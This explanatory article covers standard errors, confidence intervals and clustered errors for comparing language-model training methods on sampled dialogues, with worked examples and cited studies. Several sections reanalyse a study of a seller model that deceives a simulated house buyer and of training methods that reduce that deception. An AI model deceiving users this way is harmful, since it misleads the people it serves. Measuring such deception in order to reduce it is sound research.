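# Standard errors over sampled dialogues when comparing language-model training methods

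## How sampled dialogues are used to compare training methods

A standard error over sampled dialogues measures how much an average conversation score would vary if researchers sampled the conversations again. It matters in papers that compare ways of training language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, for which there are many methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more probable. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single replies, each marked good or bad. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, computes a reward for text the model generates and adjusts the model in small steps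 towards text with a higher reward.

The obvious way to test a conversational model is to have a conversation with it. Human partners are slow and expensive, so a second language model usually plays the human, and often a third scores the dialogue. Researchers then compare training methods using a few average scores, which are sometimes very close together.

### One comparison, step by step

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) applies the whole procedure to a small sales task in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house.

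They started from Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it separately with SFT, KTO, PPO and REINFORCE (an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm). A *training method* is the combination of algorithm, data and settings. A *training run* is one execution of that method with one random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the training examples. Each run produces one trained model, called a *checkpoint*. The dialogues only test a checkpoint, but people usually want to draw a conclusion about the method.

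A *scenario* is the starting conditions of a dialogue: the task, the persona, the private facts and the opening prompt. In the house task, both sides receive the same general instructions, and each also receives a private prompt. The seller's prompt lists the true features of the house. A fair comparison runs every checkpoint on the same scenarios. For this reason, *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's habit of siding with the user against the evidence), uses 500 fixed scenarios. Each contains a plan for the user's five messages, a profile of the user and a texting style, so that only the assistant under test changes between evaluations.

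The checkpoint then exchanges messages with a *user simulator*, the language model that plays the human side (here, the buyer). A complete conversation is a *dialogue trajectory*, or "dialogue" for short. The model being trained can also play the human side. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a companion study by the same group, trained the model that plays the patient or student and kept the therapist or teacher fixed. It compared an untrained baseline, SFT, KTO and PPO on 40 new conversations built from 10 personas.

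Sampling whole dialogues shows how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. Scoring only a checkpoint's next reply to a stored transcript takes less computation but misses this effect. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran five-turn dialogues from 500 test prompts with a simulated user, and had GPT-4 compare the results with those of the original, untuned model. One method, trained only on final replies to prerecorded histories, won 60.0% of comparisons at the first turn and 48.4% at the fifth. Their own method, REFUEL, which trains on conversations the model has helped to produce, won 55.2% at the first turn and 58.6% at the fifth. A test of opening replies alone would have ranked REFUEL second, although it did better in longer conversations.

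A *judge* turns each finished dialogue into a score. In the house task, a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation, and the score was how much further from the truth those beliefs had moved. A judge can also be a rule applied by ordinary program code. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models act in line with an assigned persona, uses code for 78.5% of its checks, such as inspecting the final contents of a shopping cart, and a language-model judge for open-ended dialogue.

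The last step is to average the scores. On the house task, where lower scores mean less deception, the averages were 0.37 for SFT, 0.28 for the KTO variant that aimed only at reducing deception, 0.20 for REINFORCE and 0.11 for PPO. These gaps are wide, but some are narrow. Averaged over all five turns, REFUEL won 56.6% of comparisons and the next-best trained method won 54.2%, so another batch of dialogues might have given a different order.

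### Why one scenario yields many different dialogues

This procedure needs statistics because a checkpoint can produce different dialogues from the same scenario. Language models write one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities, then typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text and the cycle repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of 20 tokens could take about 9.5 × 10⁹³ forms, though nearly all of them are extremely improbable.

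In a dialogue the simulator draws its tokens in the same way, so chance enters from both sides. Gao and colleagues describe a conversation as a chain of random draws. With u for the user's messages and a for the model's replies, the chain begins like this:

a₁ ~ π( · | u₁)

u₂ ~ T( · | u₁, a₁)

a₂ ~ π( · | u₁, a₁, u₂)

The sign "~" means "is a random draw from", π is the checkpoint, T is the simulator, and everything to the right of the bar is the text so far. The model's first reply, a₁, appears to the right of the bar in every later line, so a chance difference in a₁ changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

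Suppose, as an invented example, that the house has no garage. In one dialogue the seller mentions this in the first reply, and the buyer asks about street parking. In another, the seller talks about the garden instead, parking never comes up, and the buyer leaves believing that there is a garage. The two dialogues get different scores even though they share a checkpoint and a scenario. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, documents the same compounding outside dialogue, with a single model scoring 0.80 in one run of a task and 0.10 in another.

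Researchers can reduce randomness by setting the *temperature*, the parameter that controls how random the draws are, to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token. Outputs can still vary between runs because the scores can shift slightly with numerical rounding and with the other requests the server is processing. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed usually cannot remove such effects in a commercial service. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web programming, includes two runs of the same model on the same 980 tasks at temperature zero, and 113 of the tasks passed in one run but failed in the other.

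The most direct evidence of how much repeated dialogues vary comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who ran 200 of their scenarios three times with each of three assistants and compared the transcripts in pairs. Only 2% of the pairs were essentially the same conversation, and the judge's pass/fail verdict changed in about a quarter of them. A language model that read the transcripts attributed 69% of the divergence to the simulated user, 21% to the assistant, and the rest to both. That split is one model's rough estimate, but it suggests that the simulated user deserves at least as much attention as the assistant being tested.

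### What an average is an average of

A single dialogue, then, says little about a checkpoint. Averages are much steadier, because lucky and unlucky dialogues partly cancel. If n dialogues have scores y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, their *mean* is the sum divided by the count:

ȳ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

The *variance* describes how widely the individual scores spread around that mean. It takes each score's distance from the mean, squares it, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the count:

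s² = [(y₁ − ȳ)² + (y₂ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²] / (n − 1)

(The "minus one" corrects for a small bias that arises because the scores lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true mean.) The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, which is in the same units as the scores. The made-up scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.75, a variance of about 0.043 and a standard deviation of about 0.21.

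The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to say what the mean is supposed to estimate. Let μ(c, s) be the average score checkpoint c would get in scenario s over infinitely many dialogues. A reader who sees a mean of 0.65 could want an estimate of any of three quantities.

- *How does this checkpoint do on these scenarios?* The target is μ(c, s) averaged over exactly the scenarios in the test. To picture the uncertainty, imagine running the same scenarios again with fresh random draws.
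- *How does this checkpoint do on scenarios like these?* The target is now the average over the whole population of scenarios from which the tested ones came. The imaginary repeat needs a new set of scenarios as well as new dialogues.
- *How does the training method do in general?* Here the average also runs over all the checkpoints that the method might produce. The imaginary repeat begins with training the model again from a new seed.

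The mean is the same for all three questions, but each has its own error bar. If a checkpoint scores exactly 0.9 in every dialogue of one scenario and exactly 0.3 in every dialogue of another, its mean on those two scenarios is 0.6, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of its score on other scenarios of the same kind, 0.6 is nearly worthless, because it is based on only two scenarios with very different scores. It is even less informative about the training method, because there has been only one training run.

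A second training run can produce a different score. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning rather than dialogue, includes two KTO runs with the same starting model, data and test questions but different seeds. They scored 47.8% and 50.3%.

The table lists the places where variation can enter, and the kind of claim for which each one counts.

| Source of variation | What changes | Counts for a claim about |
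|---|---|---|
| Repeat dialogues | The random draws, with the same checkpoint and scenario | Anything at all |
| Scenarios | The tasks, personas and private facts in the test | Scenarios outside the test |
| Training runs | The seed, and with it the checkpoint | The training method |
| User simulator | The language model that plays the human | Other simulators, or real users |
| Judge | The model or rule that assigns the score | Quality as another judge would see it |

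Scores depend on which simulator and judge the researchers choose, and on random variation in how each behaves. Repeating the evaluation reveals only the random variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use visual tools, separates the two sources of randomness by running whole evaluations three times, with a fresh agent and a fresh simulator, and then having the judge score one fixed set of transcripts three times. Each contributed a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point. Most studies use the same simulator and judge throughout, so the spread of the scores doesn't reflect the effect of a harsh judge or an unusually gullible simulated user, however many dialogues the researchers collect.

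*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticizes evaluation pipelines for often treating language models as deterministic functions, with one fixed output for each input. With dialogues, this means treating a sample as if it showed exactly how the model behaves.

### A running example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A team compares two training methods, A and B, using one checkpoint from each. It writes 100 scenarios and samples 4 dialogues per scenario from each checkpoint, which gives 400 dialogues per method. The simulator and the judge are the same throughout. The judge scores each dialogue from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

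| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 1 | 1 |
| Shared scenarios | 100 | 100 |
| Dialogues per scenario | 4 | 4 |
| Total dialogues | 400 | 400 |
| Mean score | 0.62 | 0.65 |

B is ahead by 0.03. Is B the better method, or only the better checkpoint, or did it just have the luckier 400 dialogues?

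## What the standard error says, and what "±" means in published tables

In the running example, B leads A by 0.03 after 400 dialogues each. Whether chance alone could produce that lead depends on how much the average score over 400 dialogues varies from batch to batch. Repeating the test dozens of times would show this variation directly but would be very expensive. One batch is usually enough to estimate it, because the spread of the individual scores determines how much their average varies.

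### From the spread of the scores to the error of the average

Let σ² be the true variance of a single dialogue's score. If two scores are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. For n independent dialogues:

Var(y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) = nσ²

The average is this sum divided by n. Variance is in squared units, so dividing the scores by n divides the variance by n²:

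Var(ȳ) = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

The square root, σ/√n, is the standard deviation of the average itself over imaginary repeats of the test. Nobody knows σ exactly, so researchers substitute the standard deviation s of the scores they have. The result is the *standard error*:

SE = s / √n

Suppose s is 0.20 for both methods in the running example (another invented number). With 400 dialogues, √n is 20, so each mean has a standard error of 0.01. Halving that to 0.005 would take 1,600 dialogues, because the standard error is s divided by √n. The standard deviation would stay near 0.20 however many dialogues were added, since adding dialogues doesn't make them more alike.

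The derivation assumes that dialogues are independent, but in the example each scenario produced four dialogues. The true standard error is therefore probably above 0.01 for a claim about scenarios outside the test. The calculations below still treat dialogues as independent to keep the arithmetic simple.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. According to the central limit theorem, a basic result in probability, averages of many independent scores follow an approximately bell-shaped *normal distribution*, even when the individual scores do not. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% interval is:

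ȳ ± 1.96 × SE

For A this runs from 0.60 to 0.64, and for B from 0.63 to 0.67. The 95% describes the procedure: if many teams ran the same kind of study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. It doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of being right. (The slight overlap between A and B doesn't settle which is better either, because the difference between two averages has a standard error of its own.)

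### Success rates

Many dialogue tests score each conversation 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is then the success rate p, and the variance depends on p alone. A fraction p of the scores lie 1 − p above the average, and the other 1 − p lie p below it, so the mean squared distance is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The standard error of a success rate is therefore:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

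The standard error of a success rate p over n dialogues is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 percentage points for 100 dialogues and 2.5 for 400. A reader can calculate it for any published success rate if the paper also gives n.

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated user for a mental health chatbot and refined it in three rounds. Before the first round and after each one, annotators saw 100 pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 67% of the time with the starting simulator, then 64%, 56% and 55%. If each pair counts as one observation, each rate has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The fall from 67% to 55% suggests a real improvement but doesn't prove it, and the one-point difference between the last two rounds could easily be chance.

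Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *TRACER*, using a simulator they built of customer-service users. Over 500 sessions, annotators identified the human 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate for guessing. Treating these as 500 independent judgments gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about 45% to 54%. Chen and colleagues fairly call this result "near-chance", but the data would also fit annotators with a slight ability to spot the simulator.

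### The deception table, with and without n

Standard deviations are much less useful when the number of dialogues is missing. In the house-selling task from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored each method on deception, which should be low, and on task reward, which measures how well the seller did its job and should be high.

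| Method | Deception score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| SFT-filtered | 0.25 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.15 |
| KTO, aimed at less deception | 0.28 ± 0.20 | 0.39 ± 0.27 |
| KTO, aimed at less deception and more reward | 0.29 ± 0.20 | 0.41 ± 0.26 |
| REINFORCE | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.23 |
| PPO | 0.11 ± 0.21 | 0.40 ± 0.26 |

According to the caption, the numbers after "±" are standard deviations. They describe how much individual dialogues differ, and the averages could be far more precise. A reader who mistook them for margins of error would put PPO's deception score between −0.10 and 0.32 and REINFORCE's between 0.03 and 0.37, and would conclude that the experiment had not shown a difference between the two methods.

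How much more precise depends on n, the number of dialogues, which the table doesn't give for each row. Abdulhai and colleagues mention 9,700 "dialogue pairs" for training and 2,400 held out for evaluation. These may not be whole dialogues, since the two sets together outnumber the 7,520 dialogues in the paper's house dataset.

It is still possible to try out some values of n. Forty would match the number of new conversations in the same group's companion study of simulated personas, and 2,400 is the most generous reading of the held-out set. For averages from separate, independent dialogues, the squared standard errors add, so the gap between PPO and REINFORCE has this standard error:

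√(0.21²/n + 0.17²/n) = 0.27/√n

With 40 dialogues per row this is 0.043, and the gap of 0.09 is 2.1 standard errors wide. With 2,400 it is 0.0055, and the same gap is about 16 standard errors wide. Researchers commonly treat a gap of about two standard errors as the minimum for calling a difference statistically significant. The published numbers are thus compatible with a borderline result and with an overwhelming one. Narrower gaps in the table are even more sensitive to n:

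| Comparison of deception scores | Gap | Gap in standard errors, n = 40 | n = 400 | n = 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and REINFORCE | 0.09 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| SFT-filtered and KTO (less deception) | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| The two KTO variants | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

A developer would probably care most about the middle row, because it compares SFT, the simpler method, with a preference-based one. The data give almost no indication of which is better at n = 40, but clearly favour SFT at n = 2,400. The two KTO variants can't be distinguished at any sample size shown.

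The missing n also affects the paper's claim about side effects. Abdulhai and colleagues write that PPO reduced deception by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, "without significant sacrifice to task performance". That model's task reward was 0.53 ± 0.21, against 0.40 ± 0.26 for PPO. The drop of 0.13 looks small beside standard deviations of that size, but standard deviations are the wrong yardstick for it. It is about 2.5 standard errors with 40 dialogues per row and 19 with 2,400. Any number of dialogues large enough to establish PPO's lead over REINFORCE would also establish that PPO gave up some task reward. (Whether the loss is large enough to matter is a separate judgment, and "significant" may have had its everyday meaning here.)

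The paper also allows a rough check on repeatability, because it lists average deception scores on the house task twice for the same eight existing models, both times without any instruction to deceive. Five of the eight pairs agree to within 0.01. The other three differ by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has scores of 0.37 ± 0.13 and 0.42 ± 0.09. If each of its two averages came from 2,400 independent dialogues, they would be about 15 standard errors apart, which chance can't explain. Either some of the batches were much smaller, or something besides chance changed between the two measurements. Both possibilities would make the 0.09 difference between PPO and REINFORCE less certain than the calculation with 2,400 dialogues suggests.

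*Deception in Dialogue*, which appears to be a retitled version of the paper for the ICLR machine learning conference, keeps the 77.6% reduction in its abstract. That percentage compares two averages from this table, 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.11 for PPO.

### Other meanings of "±"

A "±" is just a symbol for a range around a number, and researchers fill it in different ways. The running example's result for method A could appear in any of these forms:

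- 0.62 ± 0.20, with the standard deviation of the scores
- 0.62 ± 0.01, with the standard error of the mean
- 0.62 ± 0.02, with half the width of the 95% confidence interval

All three are correct and come from the same 400 dialogues. Mistaking a standard deviation for a standard error makes this average look 20 times less precise than it is. The opposite mistake makes the dialogues look almost identical.

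The meaning of "±" can change within a single paper. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how consistently language models stayed in character when simulating personas, and gave a standard deviation after each average. They checked the judge by comparing its ratings with those of human raters, using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. One table gives kappa values for humans and the judge with standard deviations, such as 0.504 ± 0.080. The next gives kappa values among humans with standard errors, such as 0.213 ± 0.052. Kappa summarizes a whole set of ratings in one number, so its standard deviation must describe variation across repeats of some kind. If those repeats were new samples of ratings, the two labels would mean the same thing, because a standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples.

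Chen and colleagues also give standard deviations, but over reruns of the whole test. They evaluated their simulator with five random seeds on a test of 3,866 sessions, and 50.3 ± 0.2% of simulated users "converted", meaning they gave the merchant their contact details. For one pass through that many independent sessions, the formula for success rates gives a standard error of 0.8 points, four times the published 0.2.

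The 0.2 is smaller than the 0.8 because all five runs used the same user profiles and merchants, so it includes only the variation from fresh random draws on fixed scenarios. The 0.8 also accounts for the chance that another 3,866 users would have been easier or harder to persuade. The 0.2 is suitable for claims about this test set but too small for claims about customer-service users in general. It is also imprecise, because five runs determine a standard deviation only to within roughly a third of its value. Dividing the 0.2 by √5 gives a standard error of 0.09 for the average of the five runs, which also applies only to these profiles.

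This affects how convincing the paper's smaller comparisons are. The full simulator matched the real user's decision in 79.0 ± 0.2% of sessions, and a version trained without one component matched it in 78.7 ± 0.1%. The 0.3-point gap looks fairly reliable compared with the spread over seeds. However, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of sessions. Some of that error cancels in the comparison because both versions were tested on the same sessions, but the published numbers don't show how much.

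Even when error bars are labeled as standard errors, the n used to calculate them can be unclear. Zhu and colleagues plot the share of chatbot messages that contain a problem, with standard errors as error bars. They generated 2,000 sessions for each simulator, two from each of 1,000 user contexts. The n could therefore be the number of messages, sessions or contexts, and they don't say which in the caption. If problems cluster in certain sessions, counting every message as a separate observation makes the bars too short. In the extreme case, where the 20 chatbot messages in each session are either all fine or all faulty, the bars would be too short by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

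| Published result | What follows the "±" or sets the bar | Variation it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, deception scores | Standard deviation | Between individual dialogues |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, agreement among human raters | Standard error | In the estimate of agreement |
| Chen and colleagues, conversion rate | Standard deviation over five seeds | Between reruns on the same user profiles |
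| Zhu and colleagues, rate of chatbot problems | Standard error | In the estimated rate, with no stated unit for n |

Large reports on general benchmarks often give 95% intervals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, calculates them by multiplying the standard error formula for success rates by 1.96. The resulting error bar is about twice as long as one showing the standard error from the same data, so a model reported with a 95% interval can look less reliably measured than one reported with a standard error.

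### Standard errors or confidence intervals?

Researchers disagree about whether to report the precision of an average as a standard error or a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends putting the standard error next to every score. The practical argument for this is that readers can multiply the standard error by 1.96 for a 95% interval or by 2.58 for a 99% interval, so the author doesn't have to commit to 95%, which is only a convention. Readers can also find the standard error of the difference between two independent results by squaring the two standard errors, adding them and taking the square root.

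A range of one standard error on each side of an estimate covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but many readers treat a "±" as the range in which the true value almost certainly lies. An interval labeled with its percentage is harder to misread than a "±". It can also extend further on one side than the other, which matters for a success rate of 98%, because the true rate can be at most 2 points higher but could be many points lower.

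The author checklist at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, allows error bars of one standard error if the author labels them. It recommends a bar of two standard errors over an interval with a stated percentage when nobody has checked that the errors are normally distributed. This is sound, because an author who writes "95%" claims a specific coverage rate and should have grounds for it. With hundreds of independent dialogues and scores away from the ends of the scale, readers can easily convert a standard error into an interval or back, so it matters little which one a paper reports. The choice becomes important in small tests and near the limits of the scale, where the standard error no longer contains enough information to build a good interval.

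### When the normal approximation fails

The multiplier 1.96 is accurate when the average is close to normally distributed and s is close to σ. Both conditions are less likely to hold when there are few dialogues. For roughly normal scores, the standard remedy is a larger multiplier from the *t distribution*, which is wider than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in s. The multiplier is 2.78 for five observations, 2.26 for ten and 2.02 for forty, which is close enough to 1.96 that the correction hardly matters.

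Rates near 0 or 1 cause more serious trouble. Suppose that a team runs 50 independent dialogues to see whether a model ever reveals a customer's private data, and it never does. The observed failure rate is 0, and the formula gives:

SE = √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0

If none of 50 sampled dialogues contains a failure, the estimated standard error is 0 and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. This doesn't show that the model never fails. A model that fails in 2% of dialogues would produce no failures in 50 of them 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, and one that fails in 5% would do so about 8% of the time. The interval is too narrow because the formula uses the observed rate in place of the true one, so an observed rate of 0 gives an estimated variance of 0.

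If the true failure rate is 2%, the usual 95% interval from 50 dialogues contains it only about 64% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with no failures.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true success rates, computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Intervals based on the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), were usually too narrow, so they missed the true rate more often than their 95% label implies. Bowyer and colleagues don't object to the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, only to its use on small, specialized tests. Many dialogue studies are that small because long conversations are expensive to run.

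They recommend alternatives that are almost as easy to compute. The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but reverses the question. It goes through the possible true rates p and keeps each one for which the observed rate p̂ would be unsurprising, using the standard error that would apply if p were true:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With no failures, p̂ is 0. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ 1.96² / (n + 1.96²), which for 50 dialogues is 3.84 / 53.84, or 7.1%.

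A *Bayesian interval* comes from updating a distribution of beliefs about the true rate with the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible, then after k failures in n dialogues the updated beliefs follow a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike a confidence interval, it can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided that one accepts the starting assumption. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the probability of each possible number of failures directly, so it needs neither the normal approximation nor any starting beliefs, but it tends to be somewhat wider than necessary.

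| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate after 0 failures in 50 dialogues |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible at first | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The three alternatives use different reasoning but give nearly the same upper limit. A team that saw no leaks in 50 dialogues can't rule out that the model leaks in one dialogue out of fifteen.

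Continuous scores have a similar problem when most dialogues score nearly the same and a few score very differently. PPO's deception score of 0.11 ± 0.21 is probably an example. Scores elsewhere in the paper run from 0 to 1, and on that scale a standard deviation almost twice the mean implies a long tail of high scores. These numbers would result, for instance, if 78% of dialogues scored 0 and 22% scored 0.5. A sample of ten such dialogues would contain no deceptive ones about 8% of the time, and its mean and standard error would then both be 0. With 40 dialogues this would almost never happen. The rarer the bad dialogues are, the larger the sample has to be before the normal approximation is safe.

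The *bootstrap* is a common remedy for skewed scores. The computer draws n dialogues at random from the n in the sample, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This interval can be lopsided, which "±" can't express. But the bootstrap only reuses observed scores, so it again gives an interval from 0% to 0% for the 50 dialogues without a leak.

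## How many independent observations the dialogues provide

The running example's standard error of 0.01 assumes that the 400 dialogues are independent, although they come from only 100 scenarios. If the judge scored ten turns in every dialogue, the results file would have 4,000 rows. The n in the formula s/√n must be one of these counts, and choosing the wrong one can make the error bar several times too short.

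### What turns and repeats have in common

Turns within a dialogue are not independent, because each reply responds to the text before it. In a sample conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues' study of simulated personas, a language model played Deborah, a woman from Fayetteville, West Virginia, and a judge checked each of her five lines against her description. In her third line she copied her partner's sentence about enjoying the parks around Duluth, where she doesn't live, and she repeated it in the fourth and fifth. The judge marked all three lines as inconsistent, so a turn-by-turn count records three failures from a single mistake.

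Giving each dialogue a single score solves this problem, because the score already reflects whatever happened between the turns. But repeat dialogues from the same scenario are still related. If a scenario gives the buyer a tight budget and a strong distrust of salespeople, the seller will probably do badly in all four repeats. The repeats show how much luck matters with this buyer but give almost no information about how the seller would do with other buyers.

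Repeats of a scenario each use fresh random draws, so they are independent of one another once the scenario is fixed. This makes it possible to separate variation between scenarios from variation between repeats of the same scenario.

### Splitting the variance

With a single checkpoint, its long-run average in scenario s, earlier written μ(c, s), can be shortened to μₛ. Let μ be the average of μₛ over the whole population of scenarios. The distance of any score y from μ has two parts:

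y − μ = (μₛ − μ) + (y − μₛ)

The first part is how easy or hard the scenario is, and the second is the luck of that dialogue. Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice the product of the parts. Within any scenario, y − μₛ averages to zero, so the product does too. Averaging the squares over all scenarios and dialogues then gives the *law of total variance*:

Var(y) = Var(μₛ) + E[Var(y | s)]

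σ² = σ²(scenario) + σ²(repeat)

Here Var(y | s) is the variance among repeats of scenario s, and E is the average over scenarios. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise.

If a team samples K dialogues from one scenario, the luck partly averages out but the difficulty doesn't. The scenario's average score therefore has variance σ²(scenario) + σ²(repeat)/K. Averaging over N independently chosen scenarios divides this by N:

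SE² = σ²(scenario)/N + σ²(repeat)/(NK)

Let the running example have a scenario variance of 0.02 and a repeat variance of 0.03, both invented. They add up to 0.05, so the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.22, a little above the round 0.20 behind the standard error of 0.01. Treating all 400 dialogues as independent gives √(0.05/400) = 0.011. The correct calculation gives:

SE = √(0.02/100 + 0.03/400) = √0.000275 = 0.017

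The 95% interval for method A widens from 0.60–0.64 to 0.59–0.65. Sampling more dialogues from the same scenarios would barely narrow it, because K appears only in the second term. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would still be √(0.02/100) = 0.014.

The same 400 dialogues can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Scenarios × dialogues per scenario | Standard error if all dialogues were independent | Correct standard error |
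|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 10 × 40 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
| 4 × 100 | 0.011 | 0.071 |

The simple formula is right in the first row, where every dialogue has its own scenario. In the last row it is too small by a factor of more than six. (New scenarios cost effort to write, so the best design also depends on the budget and on the difference the team hopes to detect.)

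### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = σ²(scenario) / (σ²(scenario) + σ²(repeat))

In the running example, ρ is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. It is also the correlation between two dialogues from the same scenario. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Because the two dialogues' luck is independent, their covariance comes entirely from the shared difficulty and equals σ²(scenario). Dividing this covariance by the total variance gives ρ.

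Replacing σ²(scenario) with ρσ² and σ²(repeat) with (1 − ρ)σ² in the formula for the standard error gives:

SE² = (σ²/NK) × [Kρ + (1 − ρ)] = (σ²/NK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The factor in front is the squared standard error for NK independent dialogues. The bracket, called the *design effect*, is how many times larger the squared standard error becomes when the dialogues are sampled K per scenario. With K = 4 and ρ = 0.4 it is 2.2, so the 400 dialogues give the same standard error as 400/2.2, or about 182, independent ones. With 4 scenarios, 100 dialogues each and the same ρ, the design effect is 40.6, and the 400 dialogues are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

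Estimating ρ requires at least two dialogues per scenario. The repeat variance is the average of the variances within scenarios. The variance of the observed scenario averages overestimates the scenario variance, because averaging a few dialogues doesn't remove all the variation between repeats. In the running example, the scenario averages would have a variance of about 0.02 + 0.03/4 = 0.0275, and subtracting 0.03/4 gives the scenario variance of 0.02. Without the subtraction, the estimate of ρ would be 0.48 instead of 0.4.

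### The clustered standard error

A team can get a correct error bar without estimating ρ by using the *clustered standard error*, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The method comes from the social sciences and handles observations that fall into related groups, or clusters. Here each scenario is a cluster.

The derivation starts from a general rule that the variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including each term with itself. For the average of n dialogues:

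Var(ȳ) = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Pairs from different scenarios are independent, so their covariances are zero and drop out. For pairs from the same scenario, the product of their distances from the overall mean serves as an estimate of the covariance. Adding up the products for all pairs in a scenario is the same as adding up the distances and squaring the total:

SE²(clustered) = (1/n²) × Σ over scenarios of [Σ over dialogues in the scenario of (y − ȳ)]²

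If the dialogues in a scenario are unrelated, positive and negative distances tend to cancel inside the bracket, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the distances all have the same sign, they add up before the squaring, and the standard error grows.

Here is the calculation for eight made-up scores from four scenarios, with an overall mean of 0.55:

| Scenario | Scores | Distances from 0.55 | Total | Total squared |
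|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | +0.35, +0.25 | +0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | +0.05, −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.7 | −0.05, +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.2 | −0.25, −0.35 | −0.60 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 0.74. Dividing by 8² and taking the square root gives 0.108, whereas the ordinary formula gives 0.087.

When every scenario has the same number of dialogues, a simpler method is to average the dialogues in each scenario and apply s/√n to those averages, where n is the number of scenarios. Miller recommends this for repeated answers to the same question and warns that pooling all the answers gives a wrong standard error. In the small example, this method gives 0.124 and the clustered formula gives 0.108, because the standard deviation divides by n − 1 while the clustered formula in effect divides by n. The two differ by only half a percent with 100 scenarios, but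 the larger figure is safer when there are few.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The MGSM increase implies a design effect of about 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

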